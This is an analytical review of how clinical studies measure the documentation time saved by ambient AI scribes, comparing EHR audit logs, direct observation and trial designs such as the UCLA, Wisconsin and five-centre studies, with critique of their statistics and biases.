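Few researchers check whether their log measures are accurate. The Toronto test-case study cites a review in which only 22% of 85 log studies had done so. In the later review by Rule and colleagues, 8 of 102 articles reported a check, and only a few of those concerned EHR time. Two compared logged EHR time with clinicians' own reports, but that comparison can't justify using the logs to judge the reports. Cerner had its measures compared with direct observation of 337 clinicians, but the results were still unpublished when the review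 came out.

*Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU* (Sinha, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) compared audit logs with screen recordings in a paediatric intensive care unit at Stanford. The hospital's software automatically recorded Epic sessions, and a researcher watched 91 clinician-days of recordings from 31 clinicians.

| Median per clinician per day | Audit log | Screen recording |
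|---|---|---|
| Time logged in | 61 min | 63 min |
| Active time | 10 min | 47 min |

Logged-in time matched closely, with a correlation of 0.98, and the two figures were within 15 minutes of each other on 83.5% of the days. This suggests that the log accurately records when people logged in and out, but it doesn't show that they were working in between. Active time, which Sinha and colleagues computed by capping gaps at one minute, matched much less well, with a correlation of 0.72. On at least a quarter of the days, the log showed no active time.

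The 47-minute figure is probably too high, because Sinha and colleagues subtracted idle time only when it lasted long enough for the computer to lock, which took 5 to 15 minutes. A doctor who left for four minutes to see a patient was counted as active throughout. The true median is probably between 10 and 47 minutes, a wide range for a measure that hospitals might use to detect a saving of a few minutes.

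Yan, Husby and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, got much closer agreement in primary care. Observers timed 101 visits with nine physicians at three clinics, and the log-based times for the main stages of a visit differed from the observed times by less than 0.8 minutes. The log could not show when a physician entered or left the room, because the physician might talk to the patient before logging in. Yan and colleagues called such steps "black holes" and depended on the observers' data to fill them, using random values drawn from the range of times the observers had recorded. They also examined the visits with the largest errors and adjusted their algorithm.

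The final agreement therefore comes partly from fitting the method to those 101 visits. Yan and colleagues then applied the algorithm to 7,474 other visits, but nobody had observed those. The filled-in values may also become wrong when physicians start using a new tool. If a scribe lets physicians talk for longer before they touch the computer, values from before the scribe will make physicians appear to enter the room later than they did.

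In the Toronto test-case study, a research assistant worked through ten scripted sessions in a test copy of the EHR, rather than in a real clinic, with deliberate pauses. A spreadsheet and a screen recorder timed each task. The vendor's figures differed from these timings by 9% to 60% on most measures. Total EHR time and time on orders were within 20%, but on one of the three days documentation and chart review were off by 57% to 60%. One reason was that when a note sat inside a larger page, the system could assign the typing to another part of the chart. With a single user and three days of data, the study is more useful for identifying the causes of errors than for estimating their usual size.

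It also found that the system counted a patient as seen only if the clinician completed a particular action, so some of the extra patients that physicians reported in the earlier Toronto survey may have been real. If so, the logged time per patient was too high, and physicians had overestimated the time they spent per patient by even more than the comparison suggested.

The Toronto study recommends looking at percentage changes when a log's absolute times are very inaccurate. As with exaggerated self-reports, the percentage change is right only if the error is the same proportion of the true time in both measurements. An AI tool that replaces typing with reading may change that proportion.

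### Work that leaves no log entry

The EHR log does not record much of a clinician's work, including phone calls, notes on paper, conversations with colleagues and thinking about a case away from the screen. It also omits web browser searches, which Sinha and colleagues note that their screen recordings missed too. They also did not check the log's times for Epic's phone and tablet apps. This is a particular concern with scribes, because the emergency physicians in the study by Preiksaitis and colleagues recorded their consultations in Epic's phone app.

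AI tools can also split one job between two systems, as in the earlier example of the standalone app, where the EHR log missed the time spent correcting drafts. The same could have happened in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, because clinicians had to move each note into the EHR by hand. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* instead timed editing from the scribe's own data, which did not include changes that clinicians made later in the EHR. Its researchers excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded edits because they could not tell whether the clinician had accepted the draft as it was, corrected it elsewhere or never used it.

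Timing the whole visit captures some of the work that EHR logs miss. Yan and colleagues piloted a web application that gathers a patient's heart and diabetes data on one screen, and physicians who used it spent about 2 minutes less in the EHR during a visit. Some of that time could have moved into the application. But the whole visit, from check-in until the patient left the room, was also 1.6 to 2.7 minutes shorter than comparable visits, which moving work between screens would not explain.

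Work can also move to other people. In the review by Rule and colleagues, every study that used vendor figures covered only physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. If a medical assistant starts checking the AI's drafts before the physician signs them, the physician's log will show a saving, but a study like these will leave out the assistant's extra minutes.

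## Timing the work by direct observation

An observer with a stopwatch can time much of the work that logs miss. The most widely quoted figures on doctors' desk work come from a time-motion study, *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky, Colligan and colleagues, 2016). Observers followed 57 US physicians in four specialties for 430 hours and found nearly two hours of EHR and desk work for every hour of direct contact with patients. People also quote the study for a further one to two hours of work in the evening, but that figure is self-reported, from diaries that 21 of the physicians kept.

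### How to run a time-motion study

Researchers first need a list of activities, with definitions clear enough that two observers would classify the same moment the same way. For example, a doctor scrolling through test results while talking to the patient could count as computer use or patient care. Some studies let the observer record both, while others require a choice of the main activity. The Australian Institute of Health Innovation's *Work Observation Method By Activity Timing (WOMBAT)* (2025), a guide to the observation app that Sinsky and colleagues used, warns against long lists of categories because observers cannot keep up when activities change quickly.

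The guide suggests that a trainee and an experienced observer follow the same person for half an hour without conferring. The trainee can work alone once their agreement reaches a kappa of 0.85. Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because a doctor may spend half the day at the computer, so two inattentive observers who mostly press "computer" will often agree. If they agree 80% of the time and would agree 45% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.35 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.64. Published studies do not always reach 0.85. In *Implications for Virtual Nursing Role Development in Acute Nursing Care*, pairs of observers agreed on 78% to 84% of intervals, with kappas of 0.62 to 0.69.

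Those intervals were 30 seconds long, which is coarse for measuring a saving of less than a minute. The guide recommends one-second windows if the app records times to the second. In *Inter observer agreement and reliability assessment*, Walter, Dunsmuir and Westbrook (2019) also argue against treating kappa as the gold standard when observers record several things at once, such as the task and who else is involved. They prefer a score called iota, which covers all the variables together and works better for rarely used categories.

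To measure the effect of an AI tool, observers usually watch the same clinicians with and without it, in clinics with similar patients. Twenty consultations with one doctor tell the analyst less than one consultation with each of twenty doctors, because a slow typist is slow every time. A mixed-effects model allows for this by giving each clinician a separate starting level:

time for a consultation = overall average + this clinician's usual difference from it + effect of the tool + effect of patient type + leftover variation

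The model then estimates the tool's effect mainly by comparing clinicians with themselves.

### An ambient scribe in Singapore

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, mentioned earlier, used this design at Singapore General Hospital between December 2024 and May 2025. The scribe was Note Buddy, which the hospital had built. The researchers recruited nine clinicians from 27 who had each generated at least 30 notes with it in the previous three months. Each clinician chose one clinic session with the scribe and one without, no more than two weeks apart, and the same observer sat in on both. Five observers timed 169 consultations, 78 of them with the scribe.

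For documentation time, the observers counted all the time a clinician spent using the computer before, during and immediately after the consultation. With the scribe, this included waiting 10 to 30 seconds for the draft, then reading it, correcting it and moving it into the EHR by hand.

| Average per consultation | Without scribe | With scribe | Adjusted difference (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
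| Documentation time | 5.3 min | 4.5 min | −0.8 min (−1.5 to −0.05) | .04 |
| Consultation length | 11.5 min | 10.9 min | −0.7 min (−2.6 to 1.1) | .42 |
| Total time per patient | 13.7 min | 13.2 min | −0.6 min (−2.6 to 1.4) | .57 |
| Share of consultation with eye contact | 69.6% | 77.1% | +7.4 points (1.9 to 13.0) | .009 |

Documentation time fell by 15%. The sessions with the scribe averaged nine patients, so the saving was about 7 minutes per session. Several US log studies that the paper cites found savings of a similar size. The saving here can't be the result of leaving out reading time, because the observers included the time clinicians spent reading the drafts.

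The researchers conclude that hospitals should not expect scribes to let clinicians see more patients, because the total time per patient did not change significantly. That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The estimated fall in total time, 0.6 minutes, is nearly as large as the fall in documentation time. But total time varies much more between patients than documentation time does, so the study could not rule out anything from a saving of 2.6 minutes to an increase of 1.4 minutes.

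The documentation result is fragile too. A simple comparison that did not account for which clinician was observed gave almost the same saving, 0.74 minutes, but a P value of .07. Seven of the nine clinicians spent less time on documentation with the scribe, by 8% to 35%. If the scribe made no difference and each clinician were equally likely to spend more or less time, at least seven of the nine would change in the same direction about 18% of the time. The model also assumed that the scribe had the same effect on everyone, so its margin of error does not fully reflect how the effect might vary among other clinicians.

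Letting clinicians choose the sessions is a more serious problem, because someone who likes the scribe might save it for an easy clinic. The researchers compared only the share of new patients (33% with the scribe, 31% without) and the number of patients (9.0 and 9.8). Both were similar, but neither measures how complicated the cases were. Nobody randomised the order of the sessions either, though it was nearly balanced, with four clinicians using the scribe first and five second.

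The observers knew when the scribe was on, and timing eye contact and computer use takes some judgement. The researchers did not check agreement between observers during the study, because a second observer would have crowded the consulting room.

Clinicians also had to finish each note while the observer was there, so the study cannot show whether the scribe reduces evening work. Those who normally leave notes until later had to change how they worked. The clinicians were experienced users, who may save more time than beginners. But they had to copy text into the EHR, which a built-in scribe would have spared them.

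### Why a simulation found a 69% fall

Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, tested scribes in a mock clinic in Toronto. Nine primary care physicians each saw four patients played by members of the research team, two with a scribe and two without. Cameras and a screen recorder captured the visits, and two people coded each video, with agreement (kappa) of at least 0.90. Documentation took up 36.3% of the encounter without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a reduction of 69%.

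Most of the difference from Singapore comes from what the two studies counted. Murray and colleagues counted typing, handwriting and copying and pasting. They left out the time the scribe took to generate the note, which averaged 29 seconds, and scrolling, which rose from 10 seconds to 40. Silent reading of the draft did not count either. Their paper reports enough detail to recalculate the saving with broader definitions:

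| What counts as documentation | Without scribe | With scribe | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, handwriting and pasting | 329 s | 100 s | 69% |
| Typing and handwriting during the conversation, plus everything from its end until the note is saved | 349 s | 211 s | 40% |
| The whole encounter | 923 s | 861 s | 7% |

The physicians typed for an average of 194 seconds during the conversation without the scribe and did not type at all with it. But with the scribe, the time from the end of the conversation to the finished note rose from 155 to 209 seconds (P=.06).

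The remaining gap between 40% and 15% probably has several causes. In Singapore, documentation time included looking up results and anything else the clinician did on the computer, much of which a scribe cannot shorten. If such work took up half of the 5.3 minutes, the 0.8 minutes saved would be 30% of the time spent on the note itself. The times measured in the simulation included almost none of this work, because the patients' charts were nearly empty and the researchers did not measure referrals, billing or prescriptions.

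Writing a note by hand was also slower than usual in the simulation, because the physicians treated every patient as new and had none of the text shortcuts that many doctors use to fill in routine phrases. In Singapore, about two-thirds of the patients were returning, and clinicians could use such shortcuts.

Practice or easier cases could also be mistaken for an effect of the scribe. In each pair, physicians completed the manual encounter before the scribe encounter, so they had some practice with the room and the software before they used the scribe. They used the scribe for different patients from the ones they documented by hand, and the actors appeared in the same order for every physician.

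The two studies are much closer on the length of the whole encounter, which fell by about 7% in Toronto and 4% in Singapore, neither statistically significant. A hospital would very likely see a smaller cut in doctors' documentation work than the 69% found in the simulation. The simulation is better evidence that scribes stop doctors typing while patients talk, which fits the increase in eye contact in Singapore.

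### Following the work past the end of the shift

Logs can cover the evening work that observers miss. Henreid and colleagues combined the two methods in a study of 20 emergency physicians, published in 2026 from observations made in 2019, without AI scribes. One observer followed each physician for a shift of eight or nine hours, recording the main activity on a tablet. For work after the shift, the researchers used EHR logs. They then calculated:

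computer time per scheduled hour = (observed minutes during the shift + logged minutes afterwards) ÷ scheduled hours

The median was 29.8 minutes per scheduled hour. Physicians spent a median of 157 minutes at the computer during the shift and 1.3 hours afterwards, so an observer who left at the end of the shift would have missed about a third of the computer work. This matters for scribes because work can move between the two periods, as may have happened in the emergency department study by Preiksaitis and colleagues.

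Combining the two measurements can mislead because they count time differently. The observer counted all computer use, including silent reading, while the log covered only the EHR and excluded gaps of a minute or more. Suppose an AI tool leads a doctor to put off 20 minutes of work until the evening, and the log counts only 14 of them. The combined total falls by 6 minutes although the doctor has saved no time. Researchers could check for this by also extracting the logs for the shift and comparing them with the observer's times.

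Some of the logged work may also have belonged to earlier shifts. The observer stayed outside patients' rooms for privacy, so any computer work inside them counted as patient care. The shifts were long for one person to record, even with a 45-minute break. The Australian guide suggests limiting sessions to one to two hours so that tiredness doesn't affect the data.

### How being watched changes the work

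The Hawthorne effect is the tendency to behave differently when observed. Goodwin, Stange and colleagues (2017), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Direct Observation Research with Physicians and Patients*, looked for it in 4,454 visits to 138 family doctors in Ohio. Nurses observed each doctor on two days about four months apart. Visits on the first day were about a minute, or 10%, longer than on the second, and doctors spent half of that extra minute taking the patient's history. This suggests doctors were more thorough at first and then got used to the observer. About 45% of the doctors thought the observer had affected them at least slightly, while the nurses reported an effect on only 17%.

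The order of the sessions matters because a one-minute slowdown on the first day would be larger than the whole documentation saving in Singapore. If all nine clinicians had worked without the scribe first, that slowdown would have added a minute to the scribe's apparent saving. With five clinicians starting without the scribe and four starting with it, the slowdown would add only about 0.1 minutes.

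The effect can be much larger for behaviour that people know is expected of them. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* found that staff compliance with hand hygiene was 24 percentage points higher with a visible observer than with a hidden one. Checking an AI draft is arguably that kind of behaviour. A doctor who usually skims the draft and signs it may read every line with an observer in the room, and the study will then understate the time the tool saves in ordinary use and overstate how carefully doctors check its work. The study could instead overstate the time saved if clinicians want the tool to look good and hurry when it is on.

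Goodwin and colleagues tried to limit the effect by watching consecutive visits, having the nurses sit in the least obtrusive corner, and not telling participants what the study was testing. Researchers can't easily hide the purpose of a study in which doctors switch an AI tool on and off, but they can discard the first session or compare each doctor's EHR logs on observed and unobserved days.

### When observation is worth its cost

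Most of the cost of direct observation is labour. A two-year licence for the Australian app costs A$3,500, but *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, the protocol for a large US trial of trainee doctors' working hours, describes training 23 observers to follow 120 trainees. The trial used observers at only six of its training programmes.

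Detecting small savings requires observing many consultations. If documentation times vary as much as they did in Singapore, a simple comparison would need about 160 consultations in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 0.8 minutes, and about 640 for a saving of 0.4 minutes. Comparing each clinician's times across conditions can reduce these numbers, but halving the saving still roughly quadruples the number of consultations needed.

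An easier option is to estimate the times instead of measuring them. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) applied standard typing and reading speeds to 248 AI-assisted notes from a Melbourne hospital. Typing the final notes from scratch at 52 words a minute would have taken 17.4 hours, while generating, reading and editing the drafts would have taken 10.3 hours, a saving of 41%. This assumes that doctors would have typed equally long notes without AI. If their own notes would have been 41% shorter, the saving disappears. The calculation also leaves out thinking time and interruptions, which are common in an emergency department.

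Observation is most worth paying for when a tool moves work to places the log doesn't cover. To check for this, a hospital can observe a small sample of clinicians and compare the results with their logs. If the two show similar savings, it can use the logs for everyone else.

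## Finding how much logged time ambient scribes save

When Kaiser Permanente in California introduced an ambient scribe, the physicians who used it went from an average of 5.3 minutes in notes per encounter to 4.8. Physicians in the same setting who did not use it also got faster. Kanaparthy and colleagues, whose review covers these data from 3,442 physicians, give both pairs of figures:

| Time in notes per encounter | Before | After | Change |
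|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe users | 5.3 min | 4.8 min | −30 s |
| Non-users | 5.0 min | 4.7 min | −18 s |
| Difference between the changes | | | −12 s |

The scribe cannot explain why the non-users got faster, but an EHR update, new note templates or an easier mix of patients might. If the same cause also took 18 seconds off the users' notes, the scribe saved only 12 of their 30 seconds. The published averages are rounded to tenths of a minute, so the true difference could be anywhere from 0 to 24 seconds. The users also started out slower, so they may have had more room to improve even without the scribe. The review's summary table wrongly gives the half-minute as a reduction compared with non-users, when it is the users' own before-and-after change. The second row is meant to prevent this mistake.

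A saving this small can still add up to a large total. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of another medical group, cites a one-year follow-up in which Permanente's scribe users saved 15,700 hours compared with non-users. *Beyond human ears* describes a rollout at one large health system to over 7,000 physicians and 2.5 million encounters in 14 months. This is probably the same rollout, in which case the 15,700 hours come to about 23 seconds per encounter, or a little over two hours per physician for the whole period.

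*For the record*, a review of ambient scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that studies comparing EHR logs before and after a scribe was introduced generally found less time spent on notes. Most of these studies had no control group, so the change among clinicians without a scribe could not be subtracted.

### A randomised trial of two scribes at UCLA

Random assignment gives a better comparison group, because the physicians do not choose whether to be in it. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to Nabla, a competing scribe, or to a control group that worked as usual. They constrained the assignment so that the groups started with similar note times, burnout scores and clinic days per week. The trial ran for two months, from November 2024 to January 2025.

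| Compared with the control group (95% interval) | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time in notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Task load, scale 0–400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, scale 0–4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| Share of visits in which physicians used the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% |

UCLA Health's press release *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time to write a note fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group, from 4:30 to 3:49, and by 18 seconds in the control group, from 4:22 to 4:04, for a net saving of 23 seconds. If UCLA had compared logs from before and after without a control group, it would have attributed all 41 seconds to Nabla. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts the net saving for DAX at 5 seconds.

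The trial is only weak evidence that Nabla saves time and DAX does not. The interval for DAX includes a saving of 9.4%, almost exactly the estimate for Nabla. The trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, compares the two products directly and finds Nabla faster by 7.8% (interval 0.1% to 15.5%, P = .05).

Improvements in task load scores, which measure how demanding, rushed and effortful the work feels, did not match the time saved on notes. DAX users reported a clear improvement although their notes took about as long as the control group's. Nabla users saved more time, but their estimated improvement was slightly smaller (the difference is well within the margin of error). This suggests that the relief did not come only from saved time.

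Some of the relief may come from the trial's design. Physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and those in the control group had signed up for a trial of scribes and did not get one. Disappointment could have made their scores worse, which would make the scribes look better. Whatever the cause, a hospital could not have told from the task load scores which product saved time.

### Analysis by assigned group

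The 23 seconds is an average over all the Nabla group's visits, including the 70% in which the physician didn't turn the scribe on. Lukac and colleagues used intention-to-treat analysis, which compares physicians by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the tool.

The comparison should include visits where physicians assigned to the scribe didn't use it, because leaving them out would bring back the problem that randomisation solved. Suppose a physician's simple visits need 3 minutes of note-writing and the complicated ones need 6, and the scribe saves no time. If the physician uses it only for simple visits, comparing visits with and without the scribe shows a "saving" of 3 minutes. Comparing everyone assigned to the scribe with everyone in the control group correctly shows no saving, because both groups have the same mix of visits.

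The average over all visits combines two effects:

average saving = (share of visits with the scribe × saving on those visits) + (share without it × saving on those visits)

If access to Nabla made no difference to the visits in which physicians did not use it, the second part is zero, and the saving on visits with the scribe is 23 ÷ 0.295, or about 78 seconds.

That assumption could be wrong in either direction. If physicians borrowed phrasing from the AI's notes and saved 5 seconds on each of their other notes, the saving on visits with the scribe would be about 66 seconds. If they instead got out of practice and took 5 seconds longer on each of the other notes, it would be about 90 seconds.

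Scaling also increases the statistical uncertainty. The trial's interval of 1.8% to 17.2% is roughly 4 to 42 seconds per visit when applied to the control group's final average of 244 seconds. Dividing by 0.295 gives about 15 to 142 seconds for each visit with the scribe.

The 78-second saving applies to visits in which physicians chose to use the scribe, and they may have chosen those where they expected it to help most. Using it in every visit might not save 78 seconds each time. The figure is similar to others for visits in which clinicians used a scribe. Preiksaitis and colleagues found a saving of 73 seconds in an emergency department, and observers in Singapore timed a saving of 48 seconds. But clinicians in both of those studies also decided when to use the scribe, and neither study had a randomised control group to correct for that choice.

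A hospital buying licences for all its physicians should plan on saving 23 seconds per visit, unless it can get them to use the scribe more. For a physician with 20 visits a day, that is less than 8 minutes a day. The 78 seconds is more relevant to a physician deciding whether to turn the scribe on for the next patient.

### A trial in three waves at Wisconsin

The University of Wisconsin ran a different kind of randomised trial, published in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. All 66 clinicians eventually got the scribe, made by Abridge, but they were randomly assigned to get it in the first, second or third wave. Those still waiting served as the control group for those who already had it. Staff are more likely to accept this "stepped-wedge" design than one in which a third of them get no scribe. The design also lets analysts compare each clinician's work before and after the switch while subtracting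 whatever changed for everyone over the same weeks.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, a talk on the trial by Afshar and Baumann (2026), reports that time in notes fell by 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes, per 8-hour workday (95% interval 15 to 26 minutes). They too analysed clinicians by assignment, but these clinicians used the scribe far more than those at UCLA, in a median of 71% of notes. This was probably partly because participants had to be willing to use the technology, complete the training, own an Apple mobile device and see at least 20 patients a week.

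The 20-minute figure and the after-hours result both exclude the most extreme values, which came from scaling time to an 8-hour day. If a clinician has half an hour of scheduled patients and spends 45 minutes on notes, the scaled figure is 0.75 ÷ 0.5 × 8, or 12 hours. A few such days can dominate an average. After Afshar and Baumann removed the top 0.5% of observations for time in notes, the saving was still statistically significant. After they removed the top 3% for work outside scheduled hours, the fall was 0.19 hours, or about 11 minutes, with an interval from 23 minutes to zero, and was no longer significant. The after-hours saving therefore depends on how analysts treat a few unusual days, while the saving on notes seems less sensitive to them.

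The trial's main purpose was to measure well-being. The clinical news site Consultant360 reports that the scribe reduced exhaustion and disengagement but did not significantly increase professional fulfilment.

A vendor can update a scribe during a trial without telling the hospital. In a trial where groups start in waves, an update halfway through would affect the first group after months of practice and the last group as it begins using the scribe. The Wisconsin team monitored for such changes and saw no drift in performance.

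### Five academic centres

The largest comparison is *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2026), the difference-in-differences study of 8,581 clinicians mentioned earlier. It uses Epic data from five US academic institutions. The 1,809 adopters are all the clinicians who received access to DAX Copilot, Abridge or Ambience between June 2023 and August 2025, including those who then hardly used it.

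Getting access was associated with 13.4 fewer minutes of total EHR time and 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation per 8 scheduled patient hours. Shroff (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes*, gives the saving as 16 minutes *per encounter*. That is impossible for a typical visit, because adopters started with 2.68 hours of documentation per 8 scheduled hours, or about 10 minutes per patient with half-hour appointments. The saving would be about 1 minute per visit. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, correctly converts the fall in EHR time to about 2 minutes per hour of clinical care.

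Rotenstein and colleagues compared each clinician with the same clinician in other months, and subtracted changes that affected everyone in a given month. Except when visits were the outcome, they also adjusted for the number of visits. The raw changes show how much the comparison matters:

| Per 8 scheduled hours, except visits | Adopters' raw change | Non-adopters' raw change | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
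|---|---|---|---|
| Total EHR time | −35 min | −10 min | −13.4 min (−17.7 to −9.1) |
| Documentation time | −7 min | +7 min | −16.0 min (−18.3 to −13.7) |
| EHR time outside scheduled hours | −14 min | −2 min | −3.1 min (−6.8 to +0.5) |
| Visits per week | −1.5 | −1.8 | +0.49 (0.17 to 0.81) |

A simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the saving in total EHR time and understated the saving in documentation time, which was rising among clinicians without a scribe. So using a comparison group does not always shrink the estimated saving, although it did at Permanente and UCLA. The 0.49 "additional" visits are also relative to the comparison group, since visits fell in both groups but fell less among adopters.

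The raw and adjusted columns do not match exactly, partly because they cover different periods. The raw "after" period begins for everyone at an institution when its first clinician gets a scribe, so it includes months before later adopters had one. The adjusted figures use each adopter's own starting date.

The main weakness is that clinicians at four of the five institutions chose whether to adopt a scribe. Comparing each clinician with themselves over time removes the effect of lasting differences, such as slow typing, but not of changes that happen around the time they sign up. A doctor who asks for a scribe after an unusually bad spring will probably have an easier summer with or without it. Rotenstein and colleagues checked whether adopters and non-adopters had followed similar trends before adoption, and found no clear difference for most months. Mass General Brigham supplied 5,007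 of the 6,772 non-adopters, but leaving it out did not change the main findings much.

The finding of no significant change in after-hours time is also uncertain. The interval includes a saving of almost 7 minutes, and some alternative analyses showed a significant fall. One of these handled staggered starting dates differently, and others left out one of the institutions.

### Heavy users and everyone offered the tool

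Published estimates of time saved differ partly because some studies count everyone with access to the scribe as a user, while others count only those who used it a lot.

| Setting | Clinicians counted | Fall in documentation time |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | Everyone assigned to it | 9.5% |
| Five centres | Everyone given access | 10% |
| Chicago | Volunteers who used it at least once | 15.9% |
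| Five centres, heavy users | Those who used it in at least half of visits | 16% |
| Primary care practices, DAX | 19 clinicians who used it in over 60% of visits | 28.8% |

The study behind the last figure, which Kanaparthy and colleagues review, had no comparison group. The Permanente figures do not fit the pattern. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* notes that Permanente's first analysis counted only clinicians with at least 100 AI-drafted notes, yet the net saving of 12 seconds is only about 4%.

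The Chicago figure comes from Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*. The University of Chicago offered Abridge to its outpatient clinicians for three months in 2024. Pearlman and colleagues compared 125 volunteers who used it with 478 non-users, after weighting both groups to match on sex, specialty, experience, earlier note times and other characteristics. They excluded clinicians who signed up but never used it.

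The weights came from a model that estimated how likely each clinician was to be a user. A user with an estimated probability of 0.8 got a weight of 0.2, and a non-user with the same probability got 0.8. This gives the most influence to clinicians who could plausibly have been in either group, and little to enthusiasts unlike any of the non-users. The weighting cannot balance unrecorded characteristics, such as an appetite for new technology.

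Scribe users spent 2.4 minutes less in the EHR per appointment than the weighted non-users, including 1.8 minutes less in notes. A typical clinician probably saved less. The 1.8 minutes is 15.9% of an average of about 11 minutes, and some very slow documenters raise that average. The median user started at 7.5 minutes, and 15.9% of that is 1.2 minutes. In the unweighted data, the median fell by only 0.5 minutes for users and 0.2 for non-users.

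The Chicago and UCLA results are closer if both are scaled by use, as above. Chicago volunteers used the scribe in 48.3% of encounters.

| | Fall over all visits | Share with scribe | Implied fall on visits with scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | 9.5% | 29.5% | 32% |
| UCLA, DAX | 1.7% (not significant) | 33.5% | 5% |
| Chicago, Abridge | 15.9% | 48.3% | 33% |

This calculation also assumes that visits with the scribe would otherwise have needed notes of average length. The close match between Nabla and Abridge may be chance, since the scaled interval for Nabla runs from 6% to 58%. But the match suggests that much of the difference between the two headline results could come from how often clinicians used each tool rather than how well it worked.

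At the five centres, clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation per 8 scheduled hours, against 9.8 minutes for the other adopters (a group that includes 452 people whose use nobody had recorded). Only 32% of adopters were heavy users. Rotenstein told TechTarget, in *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience*, that "the more you use an AI scribe, the greater benefit you get", but a hospital would not necessarily get the heavy users' savings by persuading everyone to use the scribe more.

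But clinicians also use a tool more because it helps them. The heavy users at the five centres started out spending 2.85 hours on documentation per 8 scheduled hours, compared with 2.61 for the other adopters. Clinicians who already write notes quickly, or whose specialty the scribe handles badly, have good reason to stop using it. Making them use it in every visit might save no time, or might slow them down.

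The Chicago data point the same way. Pearlman and colleagues divided users into four groups by how often they used the scribe:

| Share of appointments with scribe | Median time in notes before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–42% | 7.8 min | 7.7 min | −0.1 min |
| 42–80% | 7.8 min | 7.4 min | −0.5 min |
| Over 80% | 10.5 min | 6.8 min | −3.7 min |

(The middle change reflects rounding. The lowest group, under 18%, showed no significant change.)

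The heaviest users' median time fell about seven times as far as the next group's. If the scribe saved everyone the same amount each time they used it, clinicians who used it in 90% of appointments would save only one and a half times as much as those who used it in 60%. But the heaviest users' median started almost 3 minutes higher, so they had more time to save, and some of them may have been unusually slow for a few months and would have sped up without the scribe.

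### Why the 2026 meta-analysis is inconclusive

A meta-analysis in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) found no significant effect of ambient scribes on documentation time. The pooled standardised mean difference, which is the difference in time divided by how much times typically vary, was −0.24 (95% interval −1.10 to 0.61). That is a small saving, but the interval runs from a large saving to a substantial increase in documentation time.

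That pool contains only two studies, and both compared clinicians before and after they started using a scribe, without a control group. The review includes the UCLA and Wisconsin trials but doesn't pool their time results. Gong and colleagues were mainly interested in mental workload and burnout, so they excluded studies that measured time but didn't use a validated questionnaire on either. They also finished their search in January 2026, before the five-centre study came out.

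Much of the interval's width comes from a deliberately cautious method. With two studies, it multiplies the standard error by 12.7, where a more common method would use 1.96. Recalculating from the published interval with the common method gives roughly −0.37 to −0.11, a statistically significant saving. Caution makes sense with so few studies, since two results can agree by chance. But both studies are uncontrolled comparisons, and no statistical method can show from them what the scribe caused, so the two randomised trials are a better guide to the time saved than this pooled estimate.

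Gong and colleagues also rated the UCLA trial's risk of bias as "low" and the Wisconsin trial's as "some concerns", partly because the Wisconsin clinicians knew when they had the scribe and reported their own well-being. The same was true of the UCLA physicians. This matters less for the logged times, though knowing about a trial can still change how people work.

### What clinicians did with the saved minutes

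At the five centres, documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes, but total EHR time fell by only 13.4 minutes. Chance or the way Epic sorts activity by screen could explain the gap. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent part of the saved time on other work in the EHR, such as checking notes, answering messages and following up test results, but they did not measure this.

The extra visits could account for much of the rest. Adopters had about 28 visits a week before the scribe. If each visit took half an hour, they had 14 scheduled hours a week, and saving 13.4 minutes per 8 scheduled hours would free about 23 minutes. Half an extra visit a week would take 15 minutes with the patient, plus its own EHR work. None of the institutions required clinicians to see more patients in return for a scribe, so the visits may have gone into slots that were already free. The estimated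 gain in revenue was $167 per clinician per month, before subtracting the cost of the scribe.

Pearlman and colleagues calculate that saving 2.4 minutes per appointment would add up to 48 minutes over a day with 20 patients, which clinicians could spend on patient care, teaching or administration. But Chicago's clinicians did not see significantly more patients, their appointments did not get longer, and their after-hours work did not change significantly. If they did save this time, they spent it during the working day on something the study did not record.

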